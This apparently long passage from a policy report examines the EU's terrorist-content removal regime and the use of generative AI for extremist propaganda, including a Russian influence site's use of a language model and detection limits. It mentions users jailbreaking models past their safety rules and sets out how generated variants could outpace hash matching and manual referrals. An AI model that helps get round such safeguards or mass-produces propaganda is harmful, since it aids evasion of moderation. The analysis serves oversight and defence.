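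The company chooses the measures. It can hire moderators, install detection software or make it easier for users to report posts. The measures have to be effective and proportionate to the company's size and means. If they involve software, people have to oversee it and verify its results. If the measures are inadequate, the authority can demand more, but it cannot require automated tools or general monitoring of everything users post. The 2018 proposal had mentioned automated tools to stop people from re-uploading removed material. Because the measures may also remove lawful posts, Article 10 requires companies to accept complaints about these removals and answer them within two weeks.

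This part of the regulation is the most relevant to propaganda that exists in many variants, because it can oblige a company to look for material that no authority has found. But authorities have been slow to use it. At the end of 2023 the European Commission knew of no company that any authority had declared exposed, although Germany alone had issued 249 orders by then, most of them to Telegram. An early case came in December 2024, when the Irish regulator declared Facebook exposed.

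Letting platforms choose their own specific measures can also produce modest results. X's *TERREG Report 2025* counts among them the terms of use that apply to every user and the tools for reporting posts, both of which any large platform would have anyway.

FRA worries that companies may instead remove too much. Two orders a year is a low threshold for a service with millions of users, and a company that wants to stay below it may delete lawful posts as a precaution. A company that an authority has already declared exposed to terrorist content has a further reason to use stricter policies and more intrusive software. FRA also found that the authorities that check whether the measures respect users' rights need more guidance.

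Member states set the penalties for breaking the rules. A company that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, or up to €400 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

### PERCI and its totals

Europol launched PERCI (*Plateforme Européenne de Retraits des Contenus illégaux sur Internet*) in July 2023. The platform transmits referrals and orders, and supports the review of cross-border orders. When France sent its first order, concerning al-Qaeda propaganda on JustPaste.it, it could confirm in PERCI that the content was gone.

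In January 2023 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 22 member states for failing to designate the necessary authorities or meet related obligations. By the end of that year, 23 member states had named an authority that could issue removal orders, but only six had issued any. Germany issued 71 per cent of the orders, all of them after Hamas's attack on Israel in October.

The totals have risen quickly since then. The 2023 figures below come from the European Commission, the 2025 figures from its counter-terrorism agenda, and the 2026 figures, which are rounded, from The Brussels Times. The 2023 count of orders includes at least 18 that Spain sent before PERCI opened.

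| Total up to | Removal orders | Referrals | Referrals per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 349 | 14,615 | 42 |
| December 2025 | 2,032 | 97,900 | 48 |
| October 2026 | 3,400 | 190,000 | 56 |

Almost half of all referrals date from the last ten months or so. Authorities sent about 2,400 a month in the second half of 2023, about 3,500 a month over the next two years, and about 9,200 a month in 2026. Orders also roughly doubled in 2026, from 70 to 137 a month.

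Europol's big action days explain only part of the increase. The audio action in March and the action against The Com in June and July together produced about 21,600 links, less than a quarter of the new referrals even if PERCI's total includes them all. The rest could come from more propaganda, more officers looking for it, or more countries using the system. The totals count notices, so they don't show how much each cause contributed.

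The Commission adopted its evaluation of the regulation, listed in InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) as COM(2026) 643, in November 2026. According to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), a news agency report in an Emirati paper, the Commission concluded that the rules had been effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online. Using data up to April 2025, it found that companies had removed the content in 92 per cent of cases after an order.

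The 92 per cent rate for binding orders is better than it looks, because orders also reach reluctant companies. Companies removed 91.4 per cent of what the EU IRU flagged in its first year, when they were free to refuse, but the EU IRU was then dealing mostly with large platforms that wanted to cooperate. Authorities often send an order because a referral has failed. In October 2023, for example, the German police first sent referrals about Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad propaganda, and issued 27 orders when companies did not act on them.

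Some of the remaining 8 per cent probably involves companies with no office or legal representative in the EU. The regulation requires them to appoint a representative, but many have not, and member states told the European Commission that they had trouble delivering orders to them. FRA found that authorities send orders to a limited number of companies, not necessarily those with the most terrorist content. A company that cooperates and is easy to reach may therefore receive more orders than one that ignores the regulation.

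Like the removal rates for referrals, the figure does not show how much terrorist content remains online. In February 2026 the European Commission said it would use the evaluation to explore strengthening the regulation, and would simplify it where possible.

### Why authorities still prefer referrals

The Commission asked FRA to study the regulation's effect on fundamental rights to prepare for the evaluation. Researchers held the 62 interviews for FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) in the second half of 2024, when only some authorities had used the new powers. Several well-placed companies refused to take part, so the study reflects officials' experience better than platforms'.

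Officials and companies often settle a matter without a binding order. Most officials prefer referrals because they are faster and involve less paperwork, but companies benefit from them too. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for the Dutch government's justice research centre, notes that a referral gives a company more time to respond. This matters most to small providers, which may have nobody on duty at night. A company that acts on a referral also avoids an order that could count towards an exposure decision.

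The user who posted the content has more to lose from this arrangement:

| | Removal order | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The authority | The company |
| Standard | Legal definition of terrorist content | The company's own terms |
| Deadline | One hour | None |
| Review by a second authority | Possible in cross-border cases | None |
| Court case against the authority under the regulation | Yes | No |
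| Authority must publish figures | Yes | No |

Under the DSA, a user can complain to a platform about a removal, but the police don't have to defend the assessment they sent. If the platform doesn't mention the referral, the user may never learn that the police were involved. The public may not learn about referrals either, because the regulation requires authorities to report each year only on their removal orders, which make up less than 2 per cent of the notices in PERCI's totals. FRA wants the reporting duty to cover referrals as well.

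FRA also doubts that referrals are still as voluntary as they were before 2022. Its interviewees said that some companies may delete content after a referral without properly assessing it, because they expect an order if they refuse. The German practice gives them good reason to expect one. A company that does this would be applying the authority's judgement, but the user would have none of the protection that comes with an order.

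The European Commission had reported in 2024 that companies had become more responsive to referrals since the regulation began to apply, and listed this among its achievements. The same change could also support FRA's concern. But the DSA came into force in the same period, and many platforms were expanding their procedures for handling notices of all kinds, so the regulation may not be the only cause. FRA's evidence for the effect of the threat comes from interviews, few of them with company staff.

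One way to find out is to compare companies that authorities can easily reach with an order to similar companies that have no representative in the EU. If the threat makes the difference, only the first group should have become more responsive after 2022. PERCI should hold much of the data for the later years, and FRA has suggested making Europol's statistics on its use public.

Most removal orders target jihadist content. FRA accepts that this partly reflects the threat, but heard that authorities and companies pay too little attention to right-wing terrorist content. It also found that Muslims and Arabic speakers run a higher risk of losing lawful posts, because moderators may not know the language or political context well enough to judge them. Some people may stop posting about such subjects for fear of police attention. FRA recommends that member states regularly check both their orders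 and their referrals for discrimination. In most countries, this would be the first systematic review of referrals, because no court or second authority normally sees them.

### The Netherlands: orders without referrals

The Netherlands is one of the few member states that use only removal orders. It gave the task of issuing them to the ATKM, an independent authority for terrorist content and child sexual abuse material that is not part of the police and has no role in prosecutions. The consultancy Ecorys evaluated the ATKM's work for WODC between December 2025 and July 2026, using 28 interviews and comparisons with Germany, Ireland and Sweden.

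The ATKM issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025 and imposed no fines. Companies complied with almost all of the orders in time. WODC estimates that the ATKM issued around 20 per cent of all orders in the EU. Germany issued 727 in the same two years, so Germany and the Netherlands together account for more than 60 per cent of the total, and most of the other 25 member states have probably had little practice issuing them.

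An order is the last step in a long process. ATKM staff search public websites by hand. When they find something, more than one person usually assesses it, considering its context and the poster's freedom of expression. The authority then asks the police whether removal would disturb an investigation, and prepares the order. The content stays online during these steps. The one-hour limit covers only the end of the process, and WODC concludes that the main difficulty lies in the earlier steps.

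About three quarters of the content that staff flag never leads to an order. Some of it is extremist but does not clearly meet the legal definition, and some has disappeared by the time the order is ready. If that estimate holds for the whole period and each order covered one item, the ATKM flagged some 1,300 items in two years, or fewer than two a day. The German police sent almost 30,000 referrals in 2025 alone. That figure includes other criminal content, and Germany has far more officers for the task, but an authority that has to write a reasoned order for every item is bound to deal with fewer items.

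The Dutch system offers more protection in return. WODC found no sign of structural errors or systematic removal of lawful content. It cautions, however, that nobody has objected to or appealed an order, so no court has examined how the ATKM applies the definition. As in the rest of the EU, the safeguards exist mainly on paper. But the ATKM must at least explain in writing why each item is illegal, and the company and the user can use those reasons in an objection.

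WODC recommends that the government examine whether the ATKM should be able to send referrals for terrorist content. Supporters told the evaluators that this would be faster, while opponents feared that decisions about speech would move from a public authority to private companies. The ATKM would still have to establish that an item met the legal definition of terrorist content. WODC treats material below that threshold as a separate question. The government could extend the ATKM's legal mandate to cover it, or make the authority a "trusted flagger" under the DSA, whose notices platforms must handle with priority.

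The evaluators were more critical of the failure to use Article 5. The ATKM has never declared a company exposed, because it lacks a clear framework for deciding when to do so and how to judge the measures a company then takes. WODC calls this a missed opportunity. The ATKM could use a single decision to require a hosting provider to deal with a recurring problem that would otherwise take many separate orders.

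WODC is more cautious than the Commission about the law's wider effect. It considers the orders effective in individual cases and thinks they plausibly make some terrorist content less visible. But nobody measured how much terrorist content there was before the law took effect, and the material often moves to other platforms or into closed groups that the regulation does not cover. WODC therefore could not determine whether the total amount had fallen or the country had become safer.

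Its most urgent practical advice concerns detection. The ATKM has no automated tools, so it finds only what a few specialists can find by hand, mostly during office hours. Since it is not a police force, it also lacks direct access to Europol's Check the Web and hash lists, so its staff may spend time assessing a film that Europol's experts catalogued years ago.

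## Machine-generated propaganda found so far

The Dutch authority and Europol both assess items by hand, so they would struggle if supporters of terrorist groups began to generate propaganda in bulk. Police and researchers agree that supporters now use generative AI, mostly to speed up work they already did. Published figures on how much they make with it are rare. The most careful measurements are of a pro-Russian news site unconnected to terrorism.

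### Tech Against Terrorism's findings in 2023

In November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, Tech Against Terrorism published an analysis of 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content shared in terrorist and violent extremist spaces online. Its analysts concluded that users mainly wanted to speed up work they were already doing themselves. They also found guides to using large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

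The organisation said the 5,000 items were a fraction of what was online. Searching places where extremists gather is a sensible way to find examples, but it cannot show what share of all terrorist propaganda is machine-generated.

Tech Against Terrorism also described how terrorists could exploit the technology:

- Variants of one item, which it calls "media spawning". A user starts with a single picture or video and has a model produce many altered versions.
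- Automatic translation. A model puts one text into many languages, including some for which the group has no translators.
- Fully synthetic items. A model produces a speech, picture or video without any original recording.
- Recycled old material. A model turns propaganda that platforms already recognise into something that looks new.
- Personalised messages. A model adapts the appeal to the people a group hopes to recruit.

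The list covers what the tools make possible and is not a breakdown of the 5,000 items. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, told the magazine WIRED at the time that he worried most that terrorists might in future manipulate images on a large scale, which could destroy hash-sharing as a solution. Four months later, Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, still saw relatively few signs that terrorists were exploiting generative AI, and thought this unsurprising because the tools had only recently become widely available.

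### Europol's reports of 2025 and 2026

Europol reports on terrorism in the EU every year, based largely on information from member states. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025), which covers events in 2024, describes the use of generative AI for propaganda and hate speech as reaching "unprecedented levels", especially in the right-wing scene. The summary gives no number, and even modest use in 2024 would have been unprecedented because the tools had hardly existed two years earlier.

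Europol wrote in its full report that radical individuals could produce propaganda quickly enough to evade moderation, and that they sometimes shared it in several languages and on several platforms to reach more people (quoted by Bielby in *Europol warns of online cult communities and ‘unprecedented levels’ of AI-generated propaganda*). Europol also mentioned jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules.

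A year later, Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) reported that much of the AI-generated material from 2025 was hate speech and "awful but lawful" content rather than explicit terrorist content. Europol attributes this to developers training most AI tools to refuse illegal requests, but some users got around the safeguards and shared their methods.

The use of AI for propaganda also varies by ideology. Europol noted a gradual increase in its use for jihadist propaganda, possibly because jihadist supporters are getting younger and are more comfortable with technology. Violent left-wing and anarchist groups disagreed about using AI, and Europol could say only that some had probably used it for propaganda.

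The 2026 report contains no count of AI-generated items either, although Europol and the national authorities assessed 81,862 items related to terrorism in 2025 and sent 61,412 referrals to 99 hosting providers. When officers assess an item, they could also record in PERCI whether it appears to be machine-generated. The count would be rough, because officers would miss convincing fakes and could not always tell whether someone had used AI for a translation or a script. But it would show whether the share was closer to 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and whether it was rising.

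Without such a record, "unprecedented" and "gradual" are the impressions of people who see a lot of propaganda. These impressions deserve some weight, but they can't be compared from year to year. AI companies, by contrast, can see what their users ask for, and some publish reports on misuse.

### Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their supporters

Islamic State's official output remained low in 2025. This suggests that generative AI had not yet replaced the group's human propagandists, since output should have grown if it had. Besides statements claiming attacks, Europol counted only a few videos and no speeches by the leadership. The most prominent media outlet supporting the group, al-Azaim, cut its production sharply after a joint Turkish and Pakistani operation led to the arrest of one of its core members.

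If al-Azaim could generate convincing propaganda automatically, it should have coped better with losing one person. Perhaps it used little AI, or perhaps it depended on that person for contacts, religious knowledge or authority, which a model could not supply. In either case, AI had not made the outlet independent of the people who ran it.

Supporters' own output, by contrast, has kept growing. Europol describes independent producers, many of them young, who make short videos from pieces of official propaganda, news footage and video games, usually set to a jihadist hymn or part of a leader's speech. Some users prefer this material to official releases because platforms find it harder to detect and remove.

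Much of this work needs only ordinary editing software. GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (2026) concerns Islamic State supporters who use the video-editing app CapCut to make "no-brand" propaganda. Leaving out the group's logo makes a video harder for officials to classify, whether or not the maker used AI. A new variant therefore did not necessarily come from a generative model.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes younger jihadist supporters who openly embrace AI and make "Slop Jihad" content, named after "slop", slang for low-quality AI-generated material. According to the institute, they are changing the look of jihadist propaganda and the online communities that share it. A picture does not have to pass as real to amuse or attract someone who already sympathises, so this danger differs from the one people usually associate with deepfakes.

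Harmouch (2026), in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, argues that al-Qaeda and Islamic State both use AI but think about it differently. According to a longer headline on her Newsweek Japan article, *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか*, Islamic State wants tools it can use at once, while al-Qaeda is planning for the long term. The groups' uses of AI range from producing and translating propaganda to planning attacks.

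By 2026 there was thus some evidence for most of the uses that Tech Against Terrorism had listed in 2023, but its quality varied:

| Possible use | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Variants of one item | GIFCT reported that some supporters alter known material with generative tools |
| Automatic translation | Europol and Harmouch both report multilingual or translated propaganda |
| Fully synthetic items | Europol found generated videos, deepfakes and memes |
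| Recycled old material | Supporters often re-cut official propaganda, but Europol does not attribute this to AI in particular |
| Personalised messages | Europol reports that extremists use chatbots for recruitment, but describes no individual case |

None of these sources gives figures on how common any one use is. Research is also expanding to other groups. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) introduces a comparison of how four categories of actor exploit AI tools, including the nihilistic networks that Europol targeted in the summer of 2026.

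Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda and recruitment but not to transform terrorism overnight. CREST sees AI beginning to change how extremists work, but warns that its full effects may take years to observe. Both assessments fit the public record better than the claim that machine-generated terrorist propaganda is already widespread. Neither rules out a rapid increase later, and without counts of this material, the start of one would be hard to notice.

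### DC Weekly before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened when a real propaganda operation adopted a language model. The researchers, most of them at Clemson University, studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet and used fictional journalists. They downloaded nearly every article before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 that had appeared between April and November.

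Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the American website The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, searches for sentences from its articles found no matches elsewhere. The researchers could still trace many of the articles, because each contained the same facts, quotations and pictures as a report another outlet had published that day. The operators had also forgotten to delete some of the model's remarks. One article contained a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others included remarks repeating instructions to portray Democrats negatively or be cynical about NATO.

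These instructions help explain why the operators changed their sources. A site that only copies articles has to find ones that already have the slant it wants. With a language model, DC Weekly could take a report from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant itself. It also used the model to score possible articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

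| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Copying with small edits | Rewriting by a language model |
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit, RT | Fox News, Russian state media |
| Articles per day, relative to the earlier rate | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic diversity of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Average score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Average score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |

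The site had published much less in the two months before the switch. Using those months for comparison would have made the increase look larger, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before them. But they could not rule out that something else changed at the same time. The operators might have hired more people or received more money, for example, and the quiet months could be a sign that they were reorganising.

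To measure topic diversity, the researchers used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of this mixture, which is zero if an article deals with a single topic and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. Average entropy rose by about 55 per cent. This means that a typical article mixed more topics, which is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range.

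A second program produced the gun and crime scores by rating how confidently one could say that an article mentioned the subject. The researchers compared scores from June and October 2023, and Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have raised the later ones. The scores still rose clearly when the researchers took coverage of Israel and Ukraine into account. It is unknown whether the operators wanted more stories about crime or the increase came from the model itself.

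A 2.4-fold increase is large, but far from the limitless output often associated with generative AI. Copying articles already took little effort. DC Weekly averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week with 400 staff, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The agency's staff also wrote comments and ran fake personas, so the two operations did different work. But DC Weekly reached a comparable volume partly by plagiarism, and AI then let it publish text that readers could not find elsewhere.

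Most of the extra articles were probably background. The operation's main purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine, and the rest of the site made them look like the work of a genuine newspaper. AI evidently helped with the routine part of the operation, but people carefully crafted the invented stories. The best-known one, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media posts, and members of the US Congress repeated it.

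Exposure stopped the operators only briefly. Within months, several similar sites appeared that also used AI and posed as newspapers from other American cities. An operation like this can fill a new site with little effort, but it still has to attract readers. Wack and colleagues measured the original site's output, not its audience, so their study does not show how many people read the additional articles.

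### How persuasive generated text is

The increase in articles would matter less if their quality had fallen. To test whether it had, Wack and colleagues randomly selected ten DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. The researchers showed the articles to American adults recruited online and analysed 880 people's answers. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

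Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. Adopting AI therefore appears to have increased output with little or no loss of persuasiveness, though a study of this size can't rule out a small one.

The older articles were copied from partisan or state media and the newer ones were rewritten from other sources, so the comparison is also slightly different from one between a human and a machine writing about the same thing. An earlier experiment, Goldstein and colleagues' *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), made a more direct comparison. According to the research institute Stanford HAI, the researchers took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that probably had links to Russia or Iran,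 had a model write its own versions, and then surveyed 8,221 people in the United States. Wack and colleagues think their own results support that experiment's conclusion that generated propaganda can be about as persuasive as the conventional kind.

Both experiments used text from models that are now several generations old, so they probably understate what a propagandist could produce in 2026. But they may overstate the effect outside a survey, because participants were paid to read an article and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. On social media, most people would scroll past the article, and those who read it might forget it or see a rebuttal.

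The evidence on personalised messages is less clear. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025) cites one large study in which messages matched to readers' psychological profiles appeared more persuasive. Wack and colleagues cite another study that found limits to how much language models gain by tailoring political messages. The 2025 article calls the evidence inconclusive overall and stresses that most political propaganda reinforces what its readers already believe.

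None of these experiments tested terrorist propaganda. Someone who already distrusts Ukraine's government can easily agree that it is corrupt, but joining a violent group is a much bigger step. No responsible researcher could try to persuade people to take that step in an experiment. Recruitment may also depend more on reinforcing existing beliefs than on changing minds, because a group needs only a few recruits and usually looks for them among sympathisers.

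### Illegal and lawful propaganda

The TCO Regulation's definition of terrorist content applies however an item was made, so it covers a generated video that calls for an attack on a railway station just as it would a filmed one. The story about Zelensky's yachts was false and part of a foreign state's covert operation, but it did not call for violence or support a terrorist group, so it is not terrorist content. No authority could have issued a removal order for it under the regulation, and it falls outside the terrorist material that the EU IRU refers to companies. A platform could still have deleted it under its own rules on deception.

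State propaganda can fall on either side of this line, as Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shows. The EU designated the Guard, a central part of Iran's armed forces, as a terrorist organisation on 19 February 2026. Albanian Daily News' *EU Targets Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Propaganda Ecosystem in an Online Crackdown* reports that the designation allowed police to act against activities by the Guard's members and supporting entities in the EU. The EU IRU and authorities from 19 countries identified 14,200 links in an operation that ran from 13 February, six days before the designation, to 28 April.

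The material included speeches about martyrdom, calls to avenge Ayatollah Ali Khamenei and AI-generated videos glorifying the Guard. The calls for revenge might have been illegal anyway if they incited people to commit terrorist offences. But a generated video that only praised the Guard would have been much easier to defend as ordinary state propaganda on 18 February than on 20 February.

The operation was less complete than some reports suggested. Kamiar (2026) wrote in *Europol disrupts thousands of IRGC online accounts across 19 countries* that Europol had taken down more than 14,200 posts, accounts and links. Albanian Daily News says that investigators identified that many links, and that thousands of them were gone or still under investigation. X blocked access to the Guard's main account, which had more than 150,000 followers, but only in the EU.

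A group can also lose its terrorist status. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham was one of the EU IRU's three priorities in 2021. Its leader became the head of Syria's government after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and Europol's 2026 report describes the group's terrorist listing in the past tense. An old video supporting the group may therefore need a new assessment, even though the file's hash is the same.

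Designation helps much less with the far right. The Base, a neo-Nazi paramilitary network, is the only right-wing group on the EU's terrorist sanctions list. A generated recruitment video for The Base would be a fairly clear case of terrorist content, but most right-wing memes have no listed group behind them. Europol says some right-wing actors deliberately avoid openly extremist language in public, partly to escape police attention and partly to appeal to more people.

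Some of this material is illegal for other reasons. In 2025, Europol and national authorities sent 7,093 referrals concerning racism and xenophobia to 22 hosting providers. If a provider refuses to remove a referred item that is not also terrorist content, authorities cannot then issue a removal order under the TCO Regulation. Material that is merely offensive may be lawful.

Europol found the most striking growth in AI use on the far right, where the legal definition of terrorist content is hardest to apply. It attributes the large amount of lawful material to AI tools refusing illegal requests. A refusal can prevent someone from generating a call to violence, but if they make a hateful meme instead, authorities may have no power to remove it. The far right's deliberate restraint in public could also explain the amount of lawful material, and Europol has published no data that would separate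 the two causes.

Much political use of generative AI does not try to deceive. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and both producers and opponents of propaganda in India, including influencers and political consultants. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect. They distinguish between obvious and hidden uses, and between promoting one's own side and attacking the other. A party that publishes an obviously generated picture of its candidate as a mythical hero is promoting itself openly. The picture is propaganda in the ordinary sense, and a police request to remove it would censor a political campaign.

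## Where flagging, matching and classification fail when every item is new

No public evidence suggests that terrorist groups have flooded platforms with generated material, but the figures for the existing system are good enough to estimate how it would cope if they did. Referrals would fall behind almost at once, because officers assess each item by hand. Hash matching would work as long as people kept reposting the same versions. Classifiers can recognise new items, but most of their alarms are false when the target content is rare.

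### Referrals against cheap text

According to The Brussels Times, authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals through PERCI in the 40 months to October 2026, an average of about 4,750 a month. The pace has risen to about 9,200 a month in 2026.

Suppose someone has a language model write 100,000 texts of about 200 words each. Model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the job would take roughly 27 million tokens. Prices differ widely between models. The texts would cost about $27 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or about $270 at $10 per million. A user running an open-weight model on their own computer would pay for little more than the electricity.

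Referring each text separately would take the authorities 21 months at their average pace, or 11 months at their 2026 pace, and they could do nothing else in that time. Even if an officer needed only three minutes to read a text, check for conflicts with investigations and record the address, the whole set would take 5,000 hours, about three years' work for one person. At $40 an hour, that would cost $200,000, more than 700 times the higher of the two prices for generating the texts, so hiring more officers would not close the gap.

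Police can refer more links for short periods. In the audio action of March 2026, they referred 17,298 in one day, but Europol and national investigators had spent weeks preparing for the action. Referring 100,000 texts would take nearly six actions of that size.

The comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because each text still has to be posted from an account, somewhere people might see it. Referrals also account for a small part of removals, since most begin with companies' own tools. The shortage of officers would therefore matter most for small hosting providers without detection software, which may learn about an item only from a police notice.

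### What matching can stop

Hash matching does not need an officer for every upload, but someone has to find a first copy before a company can share its hash. Suppose that people post each variant k times. A moderator, a classifier or a user's report has to catch the first posting, and matching can then stop the other k − 1 at most. The largest share of postings it can stop is therefore:

(k − 1) / k = 1 − 1/k

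This is simple arithmetic for illustration and does not come from a published study. For 100,000 postings, it gives these results:

| Postings per variant (k) | Different variants | Most postings that matching can stop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 99,900 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |

If 100,000 postings are made up of variants posted 1,000 times each, people or classifiers have to recognise 100 variants, which a few moderators could do in a day. If each variant is posted 10 times, they have to recognise 10,000, although matching still stops nine postings out of ten. If each variant is posted only once, the database contains only the hashes of files that nobody will post again.

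Two files count as the same variant here if their perceptual hashes are within the match threshold. A compressed copy of a video therefore raises k instead of adding a variant. A newly generated picture with the same message as an old one is a new variant, because the two have no image in common.

The formula also assumes that someone finds the first posting. If m postings appear before the hash reaches other companies, matching can stop at most 1 − m/k of the total. With three early postings, the delay hardly matters for a film that supporters post 1,000 times, because matching can still stop up to 99.7 per cent of the postings, but the maximum falls to 70 per cent for a variant that they post ten times.

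The formula still holds when some variants are much more popular than others, as long as k is the average number of copies per variant. After the Christchurch attack that average was about 1,900, which gives a maximum of 99.95 per cent. Facebook blocked at upload about 80 per cent of the copies it removed. It presumably fell short of the maximum because it was still discovering new variants while people posted them, and because its software failed to recognise some altered copies.

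Short texts are harder to match than videos. GIFCT's database covers only about 200 distinct texts, all from PDFs, so companies cannot use it to find ordinary posts. For those, they already depend on software that assesses the content of the text.

### Judging meaning instead of copies

Most such software starts with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or picture. Developers train the network so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. "The trains are not running tomorrow" and "Rail services are cancelled on Tuesday" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be similar. A network trained on pictures and their captions can also give a photograph of a station an embedding similar to that of the words "railway station".

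A company can search for uploads whose embeddings are close to those of known propaganda. It can also train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. The classifier scores each new upload, and the company chooses how high a score must be for it to delete the upload or send it to a moderator. Neither method needs an earlier copy of the item, so both still work when k is 1.

But items on the same subject can have opposite purposes. A news report about an Islamic State speech repeats the speech's main claims and may quote it at length, so the two embeddings may well be close. A propaganda video that a lecturer posts for teaching has the same embedding and the same hash as the copies that supporters post.

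A newer method is to give a language model the company's written rules and have it classify whether an item breaks them. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents classifiers for Polish, credits Llama Guard with pioneering this approach. A company that changes its rules can rewrite the instructions instead of collecting thousands of new examples. Some of these models use more than two categories. Qwen3Guard, for instance, sorts items into safe, controversial and unsafe, and a platform could send the controversial ones to a person.

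Saltman and Gilmour list text classification and the recognition of extremist groups' logos among the tools platforms already use. They point out that many established measures also work on AI-generated material. For example, a classifier can detect calls for violence whether a person or a model wrote them. But extremist groups change their language and symbols, so Saltman and Gilmour want specialists to oversee the continuous collection of new training examples.

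### How accurate the software is

A classifier's precision is the share of the items it flags that break the rules, and its recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it flags. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high.

*CoPE* (2025) introduces a small language model that labels content according to a written policy, and compares it with four other models on hate speech:

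| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A-9B | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 78% | 87% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 68% | 98% | 80% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88% | 64% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 96% | 73% |

GPT-4o was nearly always right when it flagged a post, but it missed 22 per cent of the hate speech. ShieldGemma missed only 2 per cent, but almost a third of its flags were wrong. The small CoPE model had the best balance between missed posts and wrong flags. It also cost a fraction as much as GPT-4o, which matters to a platform that has to check millions of uploads.

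Scores on extremist content and propaganda are lower. For *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024), Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues collected about 2,500 posts each in English, French and Arabic from social media, Telegram and forums. The English and French posts were mostly far-right, and the Arabic posts mostly jihadist. They trained a classifier to sort the posts into five levels by how strongly each called for action. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five levels, was about 66 per cent in French, 65 in English and 59 in Arabic. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for hate speech, because choosing between five levels is harder than answering yes or no.

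Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about how to label a post. A contractor with expertise in radical content labelled the posts first, and two trained linguists then relabelled all the French ones and many of the English ones. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement on calls to action was 0.43 in French and only 0.13 in English. When Riabi and colleagues trained the French classifier on the contractor's labels and tested it against the labels most annotators chose, its score fell from 66 to 53 per cent. Better software would not remove this problem, because a classifier can only be as consistent as the people who define its task. National authorities also disagree about what counts as glorification.

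Large general-purpose models are not reliably better. *ProBel* (2026) tested whether models could tell if English and Arabic texts were propaganda of any kind. GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of about 0.65 in Arabic and 0.66 in English, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5 in English but no better than chance in Arabic. A model the researchers trained specifically for the task reached 0.76 in Arabic and 0.74 in English. Newer models may well do better, but a platform should not assume that a model that is good at other work can recognise propaganda without being trained to.

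In smaller languages, a shortage of examples adds to these problems. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' coded vocabulary, notes that the available datasets cover few ideologies and few languages. Developers often fill the gap with translations. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one family of moderation models covers 17 languages and another covers 119, but much of their training data is machine-translated from English. Translated examples can teach a model to recognise a threat in Finnish or Maltese, but they are less likely to contain the slogans, historical references and jokes that local extremists use.

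A language's structure can also make detection harder. Kazakh builds long words by adding endings to a root, so the same root can appear in many forms. Bolatbek, Sagynay and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of offensive content in the Kazakh language using machine learning*, found that standard methods needed considerable adaptation before they could detect religious extremism and other harmful content. They achieved high accuracy after reducing words to their roots and analysing short sequences of words. Detection can therefore work in small languages, but someone has to adapt the methods to each one.

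An overall accuracy figure can hide a failure in a particular language. *SingGuard* (2026), which tested moderation models on harmful requests in many languages, found that several models flagged too little outside English. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and a model flags two of those and nothing else. It misses 18 of the 20 harmful posts, but its accuracy is 98.2 per cent, because it classifies 982 posts correctly, and its precision is 100 per cent.

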